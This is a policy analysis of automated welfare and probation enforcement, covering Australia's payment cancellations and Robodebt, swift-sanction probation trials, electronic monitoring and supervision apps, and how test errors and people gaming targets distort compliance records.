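The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, reports more than 80,000 cancellations under that rule in a single year before the pause. At that rate the total would pass 300,000 in less than four years, so the larger claim may include nearly every cancellation over several years. These figures don't show whether all of the cancellations were illegal.

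In these cancellations, the software clearly miscounted the four weeks people had to reconnect. It counted from the day they were notified of a failure instead of the day they were notified that they had to reconnect, which cut the time available by two days. Someone about to reconnect on the last day would have lost a payment because of the error, but someone who had started a job and never meant to return would have lost it anyway. The number of unlawful cancellations could therefore be much higher than the number of people left without money they needed.

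The department has not endorsed the 300,000 figure. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Simon Duggan (2026), the department's secretary and most senior official, referred in August to "potentially incorrect payment cancellation decisions" without saying how many there were. In October 2026 the department started sending out batches of invitations to claim compensation, and people can also claim without an invitation. The number of successful claims will give a minimum for the harm but not the total, because many people will have moved, given up or never heard of the scheme.

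### The earlier failure, Robodebt

An Australian welfare agency had automated an unlawful decision before. The Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tried to identify people who had been overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. If people did not supply old payslips, the system spread their income evenly across the period. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and was then unemployed for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had correctly reported earning nothing. The system then treated part of their benefit as a debt. In 2021, the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of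 public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". It also found, in a passage that the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, that "removing the human element" had been a key factor in the harm.

Robodebt and the compliance framework both applied fixed rules, and both worked as designed. Robodebt's rule produced false figures for people's earnings. The framework's cancellation rule could be unlawful even when the facts were right, because it left out a decision that the law required. Robodebt also affected hundreds of times as many people as the 964 confirmed cases. Only two months after the Royal Commission on Robodebt reported, the department learned that its cancellations under the framework might be unlawful, but it let them continue for most of another year.

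### The penalties return

In December 2025 the government funded work to fix the system. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) promised that human decision-makers would consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before reducing or cancelling someone's payment for failing to meet these duties. The department also said it would remove automated decisions "where required by law".

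Two parts of the framework resumed on October 26, 2026, according to DEWR. The department can again cancel payments to people who don't reconnect within four weeks, and suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work or fail to start a job they have accepted. Duggan had made the restart conditional on successful testing, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards. In 2022, Parliament had required legal protections for people who use the digital system, but these were still in draft.

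Welfare groups had asked the government not to go ahead. The Point reported their warning that legal questions remained unresolved, and the Antipoverty Centre's estimate that about a million people must complete activities to receive their payments. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) says in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that the resumed cancellations can happen without human oversight. The department's promises don't clearly rule this out, because Duggan discussed human involvement only when talking about the penalties that are still on hold. Having an official call people who miss a four-week deadline before their payments are cancelled would be an easy precaution, given how many reported failures were dismissed after a conversation.

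The department has not yet restored the penalties Leah faced in the Penalty Zone. It expects to do so in the first quarter of 2027, along with cancellations for refusing work or losing a job through misconduct. Shepparton News reported that Duggan had told a Senate committee they would take longer because they were more complex to restore lawfully. Officials will have to answer the question that the software left out when they apply these penalties.

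## Does swift, certain punishment work on probation, and can devices deliver it?

Traditional American probation works much like the Australian system, in which job seekers collected several demerits before they received the heaviest penalties, but more is at stake. Probation lets a convicted person live in the community under a court's rules. A probationer could fail drug tests and skip appointments for months without consequence, until a judge lost patience, revoked the probation and imposed a long prison term. Since 2004, some courts have tried jailing probationers for a few days soon after each violation. In the trials of this approach, officers and judges made the decisions without a learning system.

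### Why a small penalty might deter more than a large one

Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, argue that crime attracts impulsive people, who roughly speaking give little weight to delayed punishment. Suppose a violation carries a one in 20 chance of 200 days in prison. That averages 10 days, more than three times as heavy as a guaranteed three days in jail. But if the prison term would start six months later, and each month of delay halves how much the person cares about a loss, the 200 days feel like about three, and a one in 20 chance of them feels like a few hours.

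They also argue that a court has to start with few people and expand slowly, because it can handle only so many violations. If it can deal with 20 a month and probationers commit 200, each violation has a 10% chance of a penalty, which encourages more violations. If probationers commit only 20, the court can penalize every one. Software that detected more violations would not help much unless judges and jails could also handle more cases.

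### Hawaii's HOPE program

Judge Steven Alm started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) in Honolulu in 2004 with about three dozen probationers. At a warning hearing, a judge tells probationers that every violation will bring a short jail stay. They must phone a hotline each weekday morning to learn whether they have a drug test that day. At first they are tested about six times a month, whereas people on ordinary probation have one test a month, scheduled in advance. Officers immediately arrest anyone who fails a morning test, and a judge may hear the case within hours, according to Bulman's *Hawaii HOPE*. People with jobs can often serve their time on weekends.

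The program depends on simpler paperwork. Officers previously had to write several pages about months of violations to seek revocation of someone's probation. Under HOPE, the officer faxes a two-page form about one recent violation, and the average hearing takes less than seven minutes. Treatment is available on request, but the court orders it only for people who keep failing. In Alm's pilot, about half of the participants had no missed or positive drug test in their first year, and the court ordered treatment for about 15%.

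The main trial began in October 2007. A computer assigned 330 of 493 high-risk probationers to HOPE, according to the Pew Center on the States, a research group, and the rest stayed on ordinary probation. Over the next year, police arrested 21% of the HOPE group and 47% of the others. HOPE probationers missed 9% of their appointments, compared with 23% for the others, and 13% of their drug tests were positive, compared with 46%. The comparison group knew when its drug tests were coming, so the test results understate the difference in drug use. Judges sentenced HOPE probationers to about half as many days behind bars, 138 compared with 267.

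The advantage shrank over time. In *HOPE II*, Hawken, Kulick and colleagues (2016) followed the same people for 76 months and counted an average of 0.91 new charges in the HOPE group and 1.12 in the other group. They call this difference significant, but its p-value was 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Most of the difference came from drug charges, and property crime hardly differed. HOPE probationers were still about half as likely to return to prison (13% compared with 27%). Some of that gap reflects a change in judges' behavior, since HOPE lets them order a short jail stay where they might once have revoked probation.

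Punishment was also much less certain than the theory requires. In court records, about 65% of recorded violations led to a sanction. Officers put the figure at about 90%, and the 38 probationers who answered a survey thought a sanction was almost guaranteed. Officers nearly always reported positive drug tests but used their discretion over missed appointments. If people already expect punishment every time, software that punished every recorded violation might deter few of them further. It would also impose about 50% more sanctions for the same number of recorded violations.

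### Four counties and Delaware

The US Department of Justice then paid for a larger test in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. In *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 1,504 people to HOPE or ordinary probation in one county in each state. HOPE did not reduce reoffending, but 30% of HOPE probationers missed a visit to their officer, compared with 44% of those on ordinary probation, and fewer fell behind on fees and fines.

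HOPE probationers spent an average of 47 days in jail, compared with 33 for the others, which adds up to roughly 28 extra years across the HOPE group. Some told interviewers they had lost jobs because they couldn't fit frequent drug tests around their work. In Hawaii's pilot, the evaluators had estimated that HOPE cost $1,400 more per person each year but saved over $6,000 in incarceration. In the four counties, it cost more overall, mainly because of treatment and incarceration.

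Delaware tested the same theory with a different program, Decide Your Time, for 400 probationers who had failed an initial drug test. A first failure brought four days in a secure center, Saturday treatment sessions and more frequent testing. A second brought a 6 p.m. curfew, and a third brought another five days in the center. Probation officers handled these steps, and a judge became involved only after further failure. CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates justice programs, classes the program as ineffective.

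| Trial (program first, ordinary probation second) | New arrests or charges | Revocation or prison | Drug use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, one year | 21% and 47% arrested | 7% and 15% revoked | 13% and 46% of tests positive |
| Hawaii, 76 months | 42% and 47% charged | 13% and 27% returned to prison | Half as likely to face a new drug charge |
| Four counties | 40% and 44% arrested | 25% and 22% revoked | Fewer positive tests at follow-up interviews |
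| Delaware, 18 months | No significant difference | No significant difference in completing probation | No significant difference |

One study found that after Washington State adopted short, certain sanctions statewide, people under supervision spent fewer days behind bars and had lower odds of reoffending. But the study had no random assignment, and the state legalized marijuana during the same period, which could explain part of the change.

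### Why the results differed

Alm argues that HOPE works when courts do it properly. He told Civil Beat in *Hawaii Probation Program Is Often Copied But Does It Work* (2016) that it will fail if courts focus on sanctions and neglect good officers and treatment. But Lattimore and colleagues rated the four counties' delivery as good to excellent, although hearings were often held later than the three-day target. They also note that the federal government had described HOPE to the counties as a program of monitoring and sanctions, with treatment for those who kept failing.

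Alm's argument has some merit, because Hawken and Kleiman warned in 2009 that Honolulu's officers were unusually well trained, all with master's degrees in social work. But the officers supervising Hawaii's comparison group had the same training in counseling methods, so training alone can't explain why HOPE did better there. At most, short jail stays may help only when officers have such training.

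Another explanation is that ordinary probation in the four counties was already fairly good. In two of them, judges revoked probation for only 9% and 13% of the comparison group, which left HOPE little room to reduce revocations. In at least two, revocation led to only about 90 days in prison, so the threat of it was weaker than in Hawaii. The National Institute of Justice's *A Hopeful Approach* (2017) makes a similar point about the limits on prison time. This explanation fits the revocation results better than the arrest results. Police arrested 44% of the comparison group, almost the same share as in Hawaii, so HOPE had plenty of room to reduce crime.

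Hawaii's first-year result may simply have been unusually good. By 76 months, the gap in new charges there was five percentage points, close to the four-point gap in arrests in the four counties. Neither gap was statistically significant.

Supporters have a stronger case on drug use. Humphreys and Kilmer (2020), in *Still HOPEful*, point out that the researchers had registered drug use as an outcome in advance and that it improved significantly, but that they left it out of their main article. The final report includes it. But the evidence comes from mouth swabs taken at follow-up interviews, and only from people who were out of jail and agreed to be tested. HOPE put more people in jail, so the two groups of swabs may not be fully comparable.

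Keith Kaneshiro, Honolulu's prosecutor at the time, thought HOPE was too lenient. He complained to Civil Beat that probationers broke the rules repeatedly and stayed on the street, and that some went on to commit violent crimes. Based on interviews in the four counties, Lattimore and colleagues suspect that HOPE helps people who are new to the justice system or tired of it, while those in between treat a few days in jail as a nuisance. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

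### Alcohol tests twice a day

South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety program is the best evidence that swift punishment can work on a large scale. Since 2005, courts there have ordered people arrested for drunk driving, many of them more than once, to stop drinking and take a breath test every morning and evening. Some wear an alcohol-sensing anklet instead. Anyone who fails a test goes straight to jail, usually for a night or two.

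*Efficacy of Frequent Monitoring With Swift, Certain, and Modest Sanctions for Violations* (Kilmer, Nicosia and colleagues, 2013) estimated the program's effects from differences in when counties joined. After a county adopted the program, repeat arrests for drunk driving fell by about 12% and arrests for domestic violence by about 9%. *Criminal Deterrence* (Kilmer and Midgette, 2020) estimated that participants were 49% less likely than similar drivers to have a new arrest or a revocation within a year.

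Neither study was a randomized trial, and Kilmer is also one of the researchers defending HOPE. But the design is reasonably strong, and there are good reasons why this approach might suit alcohol. A breath test gives an immediate result, and testing every 12 hours leaves little time to drink heavily and sober up. The program also requires only that participants not drink, while HOPE probationers had to stay off drugs, attend appointments and follow every other condition of their probation, and could be arrested for any failure.

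### Rewards under supervision

HOPE's designers later let people who comply for long enough finish a typical five-year term up to three years early. Delaware's program let people report monthly instead of weekly after three months of clean tests. Both programs combined these rewards with jail, so we can't tell from their results what the rewards achieved.

Wodahl, Garland and colleagues (2011), in *Utilizing Behavioral Interventions to Improve Supervision Outcomes in Community-Based Corrections*, found that people under intensive supervision in Wyoming were most likely to complete it if they received at least four rewards for every sanction. But officers reward people who are doing well, so the ratio may partly reflect good behavior rather than cause it. In a randomized trial of vouchers at a California drug court, Prendergast, Hall and colleagues (2008) found no significant benefit, possibly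 because the judge's power to punish already outweighed a small payment. Rewards have much less support in these settings than in drug clinics, and results from volunteers may not carry over to people who face jail.

### What the devices measure

Breathalyzers suit 24/7 Sobriety because they measure almost exactly what the court has forbidden. Most other devices used on probation measure something less direct.

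| Device | What it records | What an officer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| GPS tag | The tag's position every few minutes | Why the person was there |
| Alcohol anklet | Alcohol passing through the skin, about every half hour | Whether it came from a drink |
| Breath test linked to a phone | Alcohol in one breath, and who gave it | Whether the person drank between tests |
| Phone check-in | Where the phone is, and who is holding it | Where the person was for the rest of the day |

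The most thorough review of tagging, *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of the Electronic Monitoring of Offenders* (Belur, Thornton and colleagues, 2020), pooled 18 studies. The studies' results varied so much that the average means little. Reoffending clearly fell in studies of sex offenders, in studies of European programs and in studies where the alternative to a tag was prison.

Comparing electronic tags with prison could mislead if judges give tags to people who were already less likely to reoffend. *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2013) largely avoids this problem because, in the Argentine province of Buenos Aires, cases reached judges more or less at random and some judges were much more willing than others to use tags. About 13% of the people who had worn tags later reoffended, compared with 22% of those who had been in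 prison, and most of the gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences between the groups. The gap could equally mean that prison makes people more likely to reoffend, so tags may do less good than it suggests.

The most reliable result of replacing ordinary probation with electronic tagging or closer supervision is more recorded violations. Petersilia and Turner (1993), in *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole*, reported on randomized trials at 14 American sites. After a year, 65% of people under intensive supervision had technical violations, compared with 38% under ordinary supervision. Arrest rates were similar, at 37% under intensive supervision and 33% under ordinary supervision.

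HOPE followed the same pattern. In the four counties, officers gave HOPE probationers 26,991 drug tests and the comparison group 4,942. The HOPE group had 3,770 violations and the comparison group 3,134, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018). The counting rules also mattered, because someone who missed a test and didn't turn themselves in within 24 hours got two violations. A system that checks people continuously will probably find still more violations, even if nobody behaves worse, and some of them will be false alarms.

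### How far AI has entered

Phone apps now do some of the work of tags and office visits. CJTEC's *Smartphone Applications for Community Supervision*, a guide from a research center funded by the US Department of Justice, describes a typical check-in. The app sends a prompt, the person confirms their identity with a fingerprint, voice or face, and the phone records its location. The person films any remote breath test, and the app sends the result to an officer or a monitoring center. Some apps can also alert an officer when someone enters a forbidden area. Face recognition software is trained on data, but most of these alerts follow fixed rules.

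Text reminders are the simplest feature and the best supported. In Arkansas, people who got a text message the day before an appointment with their officer had 29% fewer no-shows. In the four-county trial, HOPE reduced the share of people who missed a visit by about a third. The two measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an agency could prevent many missed appointments with a text message before it tries jail.

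People can easily mistake evidence that an app works as software for evidence that it reduces crime. *AI Enabled Community Supervision for Criminal Justice Services* (Rogers, 2023) describes a system that Purdue University and its partners built with about $2 million of federal money. A phone warned people when they came near a forbidden area and awarded points each week for obeying their restrictions, while a smartwatch monitored them for signs of stress. The system ran "essentially flawlessly" in an Indiana county, but only researchers acted as case managers, and the study's rules prevented any analysis of whether it reduced reoffending.

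PARCA, which the American company Q2i sells to probation agencies, is closer to an AI agent, at least in its marketing. An announcement republished by AI Spectrum India says PARCA uses "agentic" AI to turn case plans and risk assessments into goals, and to send people reminders, rewards and guidance. In January 2026, Q2i announced that Travis County, Texas, was using PARCA for people on probation for domestic violence. The press release, distributed by EINPresswire (2026), reports better attendance and earlier engagement as "early observations", but gives no figures or comparison group.

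Even solid attendance figures would not show whether the platform reduces abuse, because a man can attend every session of a domestic violence program and still abuse his partner. A proper evaluation would need police records and, ideally, reports from victims. The National Institutes of Health is funding research on the platform that may eventually provide this. The two announcements quote praise from the company, the agency using the product, the scientist leading the research and the head of the American Probation and Parole Association, but this cannot replace an evaluation.

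Neither announcement describes PARCA imposing a penalty. PARCA sends rewards and alerts, and the press release says officers keep their professional judgment. None of the apps described here has the power to jail anyone. In HOPE a judge decides on the jail stay, and in Delaware officers applied most of the sanctions.

Software can still influence the decision. *How AI Influences Community Supervision Practices* (Jenkins, 2026) explains that alerts and risk scores feed into case notes, violation reports and recommendations to revoke probation. Jenkins, a former probation chief, worries that AI will "quietly narrow" officers' judgment. An officer who sees three alerts and no explanation begins with a different impression of the probationer than one who has just spoken to them.

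### Remote check-ins in Britain

Britain is moving in the same direction, partly because its prisons are full. The Sentencing Act 2026 requires courts in England and Wales to suspend most prison terms of a year or less, which will put more people under supervision. The Ministry of Justice plans to electronically tag tens of thousands more people.

In 2025 the ministry also announced a pilot of remote check-ins in four probation regions of England. People record short videos on their phones and answer questions about what they have been doing, and software checks that the face matches. A failed match or a worrying answer triggers an alert to probation staff, who decide how to respond. The ministry presented the pilot as a way to watch offenders more closely, but an announcement can't show whether the pilot makes anyone safer. If check-ins replace some office visits, they could save people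 travel and time off work. If the ministry adds them to existing visits, the American trials suggest that the check-ins will mostly produce more violations.

### Prison without walls

Legal scholars Mirko Bagaric, Dan Hunter and Gabrielle Wolf proposed giving devices far more power in *Technological Incarceration and the End of the Prison Crisis* (2018). They suggest that most American prisoners could serve their sentences outside prison, confined to set areas and wearing GPS anklets and body sensors. Computers would check the data for escapes or suspicious activity, and a remotely controlled electric device would immobilize anyone who tried to escape or commit a crime.

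The criminologist Mike Nellis finds this both implausible and disturbing. In *Thinking about the futures of electronic monitoring*, he argues that mass incarceration grew out of racism, extreme inequality and a dismantled safety net rather than from a shortage of alternatives to prison. He also objects that probation officers have no part in the plan, and that respected scholars have made a very harsh form of monitoring look legitimate, even if nobody ever adopts it in full.

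This is a good argument against expecting the plan to empty prisons, but it doesn't settle whether an individual prisoner would be better off. American prisons are often violent, and they separate people from their children and jobs. Many prisoners might well choose to live at home in a harness, even knowing it could shock them. The proposal is appalling compared with freedom, but Bagaric and co-authors are comparing it with prison.

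The comparison holds only for people who would otherwise be in prison. Once the equipment existed, courts could also order it for people who now get probation or an ordinary tag, and those people would be much worse off. Nellis similarly worries that phone monitoring is cheap enough to spread to low-risk people who would otherwise have little supervision. A legislature could limit the harness to people already serving prison sentences, but judges might then send someone to prison knowing that the harness would follow.

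The electric device is also the hardest part to defend. If an ordinary tag raises a false alert, an officer can phone the wearer before taking any action. A device meant to stop a crime in progress has to act within seconds, and it might shock someone who is running for a bus or pulling a child out of the road. Prison guards also make terrible mistakes with force, but they can usually see the person they are using it on.

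The Argentine results came from ordinary electronic tags, which can't hurt the wearer remotely. A government that wanted fewer people in prison could start with these tags.

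## How do monitoring errors and gaming distort the record?

Anyone who rewards or punishes people for monitored behavior relies on a record of who complied. That record can be wrong because of a monitoring error or because somebody manipulated it. The effect of errors is calculated the same way whether an official, a fixed-rule system or an AI agent acts on the result.

### What a 2% error rate means

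Suppose an agency checks 10,000 people every week, and 5% of them break the rule. The check catches 90% of the people who break it and wrongly flags 2% of those who comply.

| | Broke the rule | Complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 190 | 640 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,310 | 9,360 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 640 flags, 190 (about 30%) are wrong, even though the agency could truthfully say that its check correctly clears 98% of compliant people. Compliant people outnumber the others by 19 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

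As fewer people break a rule, a larger share of flags are wrong. If only 1% of people break it, the same check gives 90 true flags and 198 false ones, so more than two thirds are wrong. An agency that extends monitoring from high-risk people to low-risk ones therefore needs a more accurate check.

Each person's risk of a false flag also grows over time. Someone who complies every week has a 41% chance of at least one within 26 weeks (1 − 0.98²⁶).

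### When several strikes protect people

Many programs wait for several failures before they impose a heavy penalty, as Australia does with its demerits. This rarely leads to wrongful penalties if the errors are independent, meaning that one false flag doesn't make another more likely. Someone who always complies then has about a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of collecting five false flags in 26 weeks, so the agency would wrongly penalize one or two of 9,500 such people.

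But suppose the 190 false flags go to the same 190 people every week because each has an unrecorded illness. The error rate is still 2% and the weekly totals are the same, but after five weeks all 190 people have five strikes. Leah, the invented carer in the Australian example, has this kind of problem because her father's dementia will keep making her miss appointments.

An agency can tell these situations apart by counting how many different people receive the false flags, but it first has to find out which flags are false. Asking about the cause after a second flag would help Leah more than waiting for a fifth.

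### How false flags weaken a penalty

A penalty motivates people only to the extent that complying makes them less likely to receive it:

*motive to comply = (chance of penalty if guilty − chance of penalty if innocent) × size of penalty*

With a $100 penalty per flag, the check above gives people a financial motive to comply worth (0.90 − 0.02) × $100, or $88 a week. Someone who would gain more than $88 a week by breaking the rule still has a financial reason to break it. If the check wrongly flagged 30% of compliant people, the motive to comply would fall to $60, even though guilty people would face the same risk of being flagged. The agency could restore the motive by raising the penalty to about $147, but compliant people would then lose an average of $44 a week instead of $30.

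The formula simplifies one from Polinsky and Shavell's (2008) survey of the economics of enforcement, *law, public enforcement of*. They credit the economist Ivan Png with the point that both kinds of error reduce deterrence. Missing a guilty person lowers the first chance, and penalizing an innocent person raises the second. In this simple model, a percentage point of either error reduces deterrence by the same amount.

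Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) argue that wrongful penalties probably do more damage than missed violations. Most people dislike risk, unlike the people in the simple model, and they also tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Complying appeals to cautious people because it's safe. Wrongful penalties make it less safe, and they also make it harder to learn what the rule requires.

People may also respond by avoiding the program or being too careful. Polinsky and Shavell point out that mistaken convictions discourage people from useful activities in which they might be wrongly accused. Someone eligible for welfare might decide not to claim it. A probationer might stop taking an antidepressant after hearing that it can cause a positive drug test.

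An average error rate can hide cases where the penalty has no useful effect. In Arkansas, someone who couldn't file the monthly report stood to lose Medicaid coverage whether or not they had worked 80 hours, so the threat gave them no reason to work.

Some recording errors are unfair but don't weaken a person's incentive to comply. If an agency files a stranger's missed appointment under Leah's name, she gets a demerit whatever she does. But she would get a second demerit for missing her own appointment, so she still has the same reason to attend.

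### Drug tests that react to the wrong drug

Most quick drug tests are immunoassays, which use antibodies that bind to a drug or to what the body turns it into. The antibodies can also bind to other molecules. *Residents' Knowledge regarding Recreational Drug Screening Immunoassays at a Swiss Hospital Group* lists several medicines that can cause a false positive for amphetamines, including the antidepressants trazodone and bupropion. Laboratories can check a positive result with mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules much more precisely but takes longer and costs more.

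Over ten years of tests on civil aviation workers, laboratories failed to confirm about 31% of positive screening results, according to *Policies and Toxicological Screenings for No Drug Addiction*. Almost the same share of flags were wrong in the worked example. *A Case of Esmolol-Induced False-Positive Amphetamine Urine Drug Test* cites a study in which 389 of 3,571 samples (11%) screened positive for amphetamines or ecstasy but proved negative in the laboratory. The equivalent share in the example was just under 2%.

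A common medicine can make a drug test unreliable. *Immunalysis tapentadol assay reformulation resolves tramadol interference* reports that throughout 2023, more than 70% of the positives on one test for the opioid painkiller tapentadol were false because of interference from tramadol, another painkiller. A patient with a tramadol prescription could have failed this test every week, so a rule that waited for five positives would have given that patient almost no protection.

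People on probation face the same problem. Yurekli and Beginoglu (2026), in *Comparison of Immunoassay Results near Cutoff Values with LC-MS/MS*, studied urine samples from 110 people under supervision in Şanlıurfa, Türkiye. Mass spectrometry did not confirm 24 of the 36 positive screening results for amphetamines or 28 of the 34 for opioids. The screening test also missed cannabis in all 24 samples where mass spectrometry found it. These error rates would be lower in ordinary testing, because the researchers chose samples with at least one result close to the cutoff between positive and negative. But a court most needs to get those samples right, and it could reasonably treat such results as unclear until a laboratory has checked them.

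Repeating a test doesn't help if the second test produces the same error. The New York State Inspector General's *Investigation of New York State Department of Corrections and Community Supervision* (2022) reports that state prisons began using a new urine test in January 2019. By late August, 2,199 people had tested positive for buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors also use to treat addiction. The prisons punished 1,632 of them, including 1,280 with some form of confinement.

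Prison policy required a second test after a positive result, but staff reran the same test on the same sample and machine. The manufacturer's instructions called for a different, more specific method. In the worked example, an independent second check with a 2% error rate would cut the 190 false flags to about four. Repeating the same test could leave all 190 in place if a cross-reaction caused them.

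One woman who had not failed a drug test in more than two years in prison tested positive for synthetic cannabinoids. She denied using them, but a repeat test was also positive. She spent 40 days confined to her cell and 45 in solitary confinement, and lost her place in a program that let her three children visit. The department later reversed the punishments for both drugs, and it now sends every positive result to an outside laboratory.

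Nobody knows how many of the 1,632 were innocent. An outside laboratory found no detectable buprenorphine in five of six samples the department sent it, but an official had picked those samples while looking into complaints. The manufacturer's own research found that an antacid and a natural sweetener could interfere with one of its tests. The company did not tell the prisons, and one of its representatives told a prisoner that the test was 99.9% accurate.

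A quick test is easier to defend when only a reward depends on the result. In California's program, a false positive costs a patient at most $43, and waiting for a laboratory would delay a payment that is supposed to be immediate. A prison, by contrast, can wait for the laboratory result before putting someone in solitary confinement.

### Ankle tags that lose their signal

More than 80% of ankle-monitor alerts in the Cook County sheriff's program were false, according to a University of Chicago analysis described in Chapman and Frazier's *False alarms*. Ankle monitors check people far more often than a weekly drug test does, so even a rare fault can produce many alerts. Devices and fixed rules generated the Cook County alerts, and the sheriff's officers followed up with calls and visits.

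The Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism found in state records that the state's monitoring center lost its cell connection with 895 people a total of 56,853 times, or about 64 times each. Most lost connections did not lead to an arrest, but the monitoring center issued 52 arrest warrants, 13 of which involved people whose equipment had technical problems at around the same time. Some of these people may have broken the rules anyway, but a court would want to know about the fault before jailing them.

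Many alerts about one person can make a case look stronger than it is, because one faulty device can easily repeat the same mistake, so the alerts may not be independent evidence. Michael Matthews went back to jail in Cook County after a sheriff's report, citing GPS data, said he had left his brother's house 15 times. Matthews said he had video of himself inside at some of those times. WTTW News' *Designed to Reduce Cook County Jail Population* reports that a prosecutor later told the court that evidence contradicted the allegations.

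False alerts also make it harder to notice real ones. Officers in Florida received so many that they turned off all real-time notifications except those for removing the device. They then missed 53 curfew violations in one month by a parolee who went on to kill three people, according to Brookings' *Decades later, electronic monitoring of offenders is still prone to failure*.

Agencies can reduce false alerts by waiting longer before they act, but they will be slower to catch people who have really gone. Cook County's court did the opposite after it took over the sheriff's program, cutting the time in a forbidden place that triggers a "major violation" from 48 hours to three, CBS News reported in May 2026. A tag that loses its signal overnight could now cross the threshold. The Circuit Court of Cook County says probation staff check whether a device fault or an emergency explains the alert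 before a judge decides what to do, and the shorter limit makes that check much more important.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, often without human involvement. An early review of about 22,000 of the computer-only cases found that 93% of the accusations were wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and Associated Press (2017) reported.

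The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a somewhat lower figure from the state's full review of 62,784 cases in which people received a fraud penalty and did not appeal.

| How the agency decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

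Together, these rates mean that the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. Most of the people affected had in fact been overpaid, but they hadn't intended to cheat. The computer had often correctly detected an overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud. This mattered because state law set the fraud penalty at 400% of the overpayment. Someone who had innocently received $1,000 too much could owe a $4,000 penalty on top of the $1,000.

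Averaging a person's quarterly wages contributed to many of the mistakes. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave interim results for cases with some staff involvement. By May 2017, the agency had reversed 6,872 of these findings, and it had originally used averaging in 72% of them. Australia's Robodebt scheme used much the same fixed rule. In this Michigan batch alone, the rule contributed to nearly 5,000 false findings, and rechecking the cases with the same rule would not have caught any of them.

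Investigators seem to have helped, since the agency reversed 44% of the cases they had handled, about half the rate for cases they had not. But the computer may have sent them different kinds of cases, which could explain part of the difference. That rate is still very high for a process with a human check. Australian officials rejected only 27% of reported failures after talking to job seekers in the Penalty Zone.

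Reversals are an imperfect measure of error. An agency under public pressure may drop cases it could have proved and uphold others because the claimant no longer has the documents. Michigan's rates are so high that neither problem is likely to change the conclusion. The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

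### When faking costs less than complying

People also create errors on purpose. They have a reason to fake compliance when faking costs less than complying, even after counting the risk of getting caught. Suppose a required activity costs someone $50 in fares and lost work. Faking it costs $10 and carries a one in 10 chance of a $300 penalty, for an average cost of $40, so faking is cheaper. If the agency doubles the chance of catching fakers, the average cost of faking rises to $70. The agency could also make the activity easier. If complying cost only $30, faking would cost more even at the original chance of getting caught.

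In drug testing, people can substitute someone else's urine or dilute their own. Laboratories check for dilution by measuring creatinine, a waste product normally present in urine. In the Turkish study, security personnel were present while people gave their samples, to make substitution harder. This kind of supervision also takes some privacy from everyone who would have given an honest sample anyway.

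Job seekers can often satisfy a target without breaking any rule. For example, a man with 10 hours a week to look for work might spend two hours on a careful application with a one in 20 chance of leading to an interview, or half an hour on a copied letter with a one in 200 chance. With no target to meet, he would send five careful applications a week and get an interview about every four weeks.

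His agency then requires 14 applications a week. To fit them into 10 hours, he sends two careful ones and 12 copies. Nobody has lied, but the agency's record shows him applying for almost three times as many jobs, while he now gets an interview only about every six weeks. Employers also receive a lot of useless letters.

### Paying for the part that can be counted

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered a worker who divides limited time between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. The worker keeps moving time to a measured task as long as an extra hour on it earns more than an extra hour on an unmeasured one.

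A stronger reward for the measured task can make the overall result worse. A school that pays teachers for test scores may get higher scores but less teaching of anything the test leaves out. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus when the unmeasured work matters and the worker is willing to do some of it anyway. Penalties can have the same effect as bonuses, since a penalty for missing a target also raises the value of time spent on the target.

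Under this theory, paying for measured behavior is less likely to backfire when the measure covers nearly everything the program is meant to achieve. A breath test twice a day comes close to measuring whether a drunk driver has stopped drinking, and a drug test measures recent drug use much better than a count of applications measures job search. Rewards for attendance are riskier, since the cocaine patients who earned coupons for follow-up sessions came more often but did no better.

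### When people know how the score works

People can also game software that sorts them by a score, including one it has learned from past cases. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and colleagues, models people who learn the rule and change their records whenever they would gain more than they lose by doing so. Designers usually train such software on old data and assume that people will keep behaving as they did.

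For example, suppose an agency approves everyone with a score of at least 50. Approval is worth $100, and people can raise their score by one point for $10 without changing anything the agency cares about. Anyone with a true score of 40 or more can then reach 50 without spending more than approval is worth. The agency can anticipate this and set the pass mark at 60, so that anyone with a true score below 50 would have to spend more than $100 to pass.

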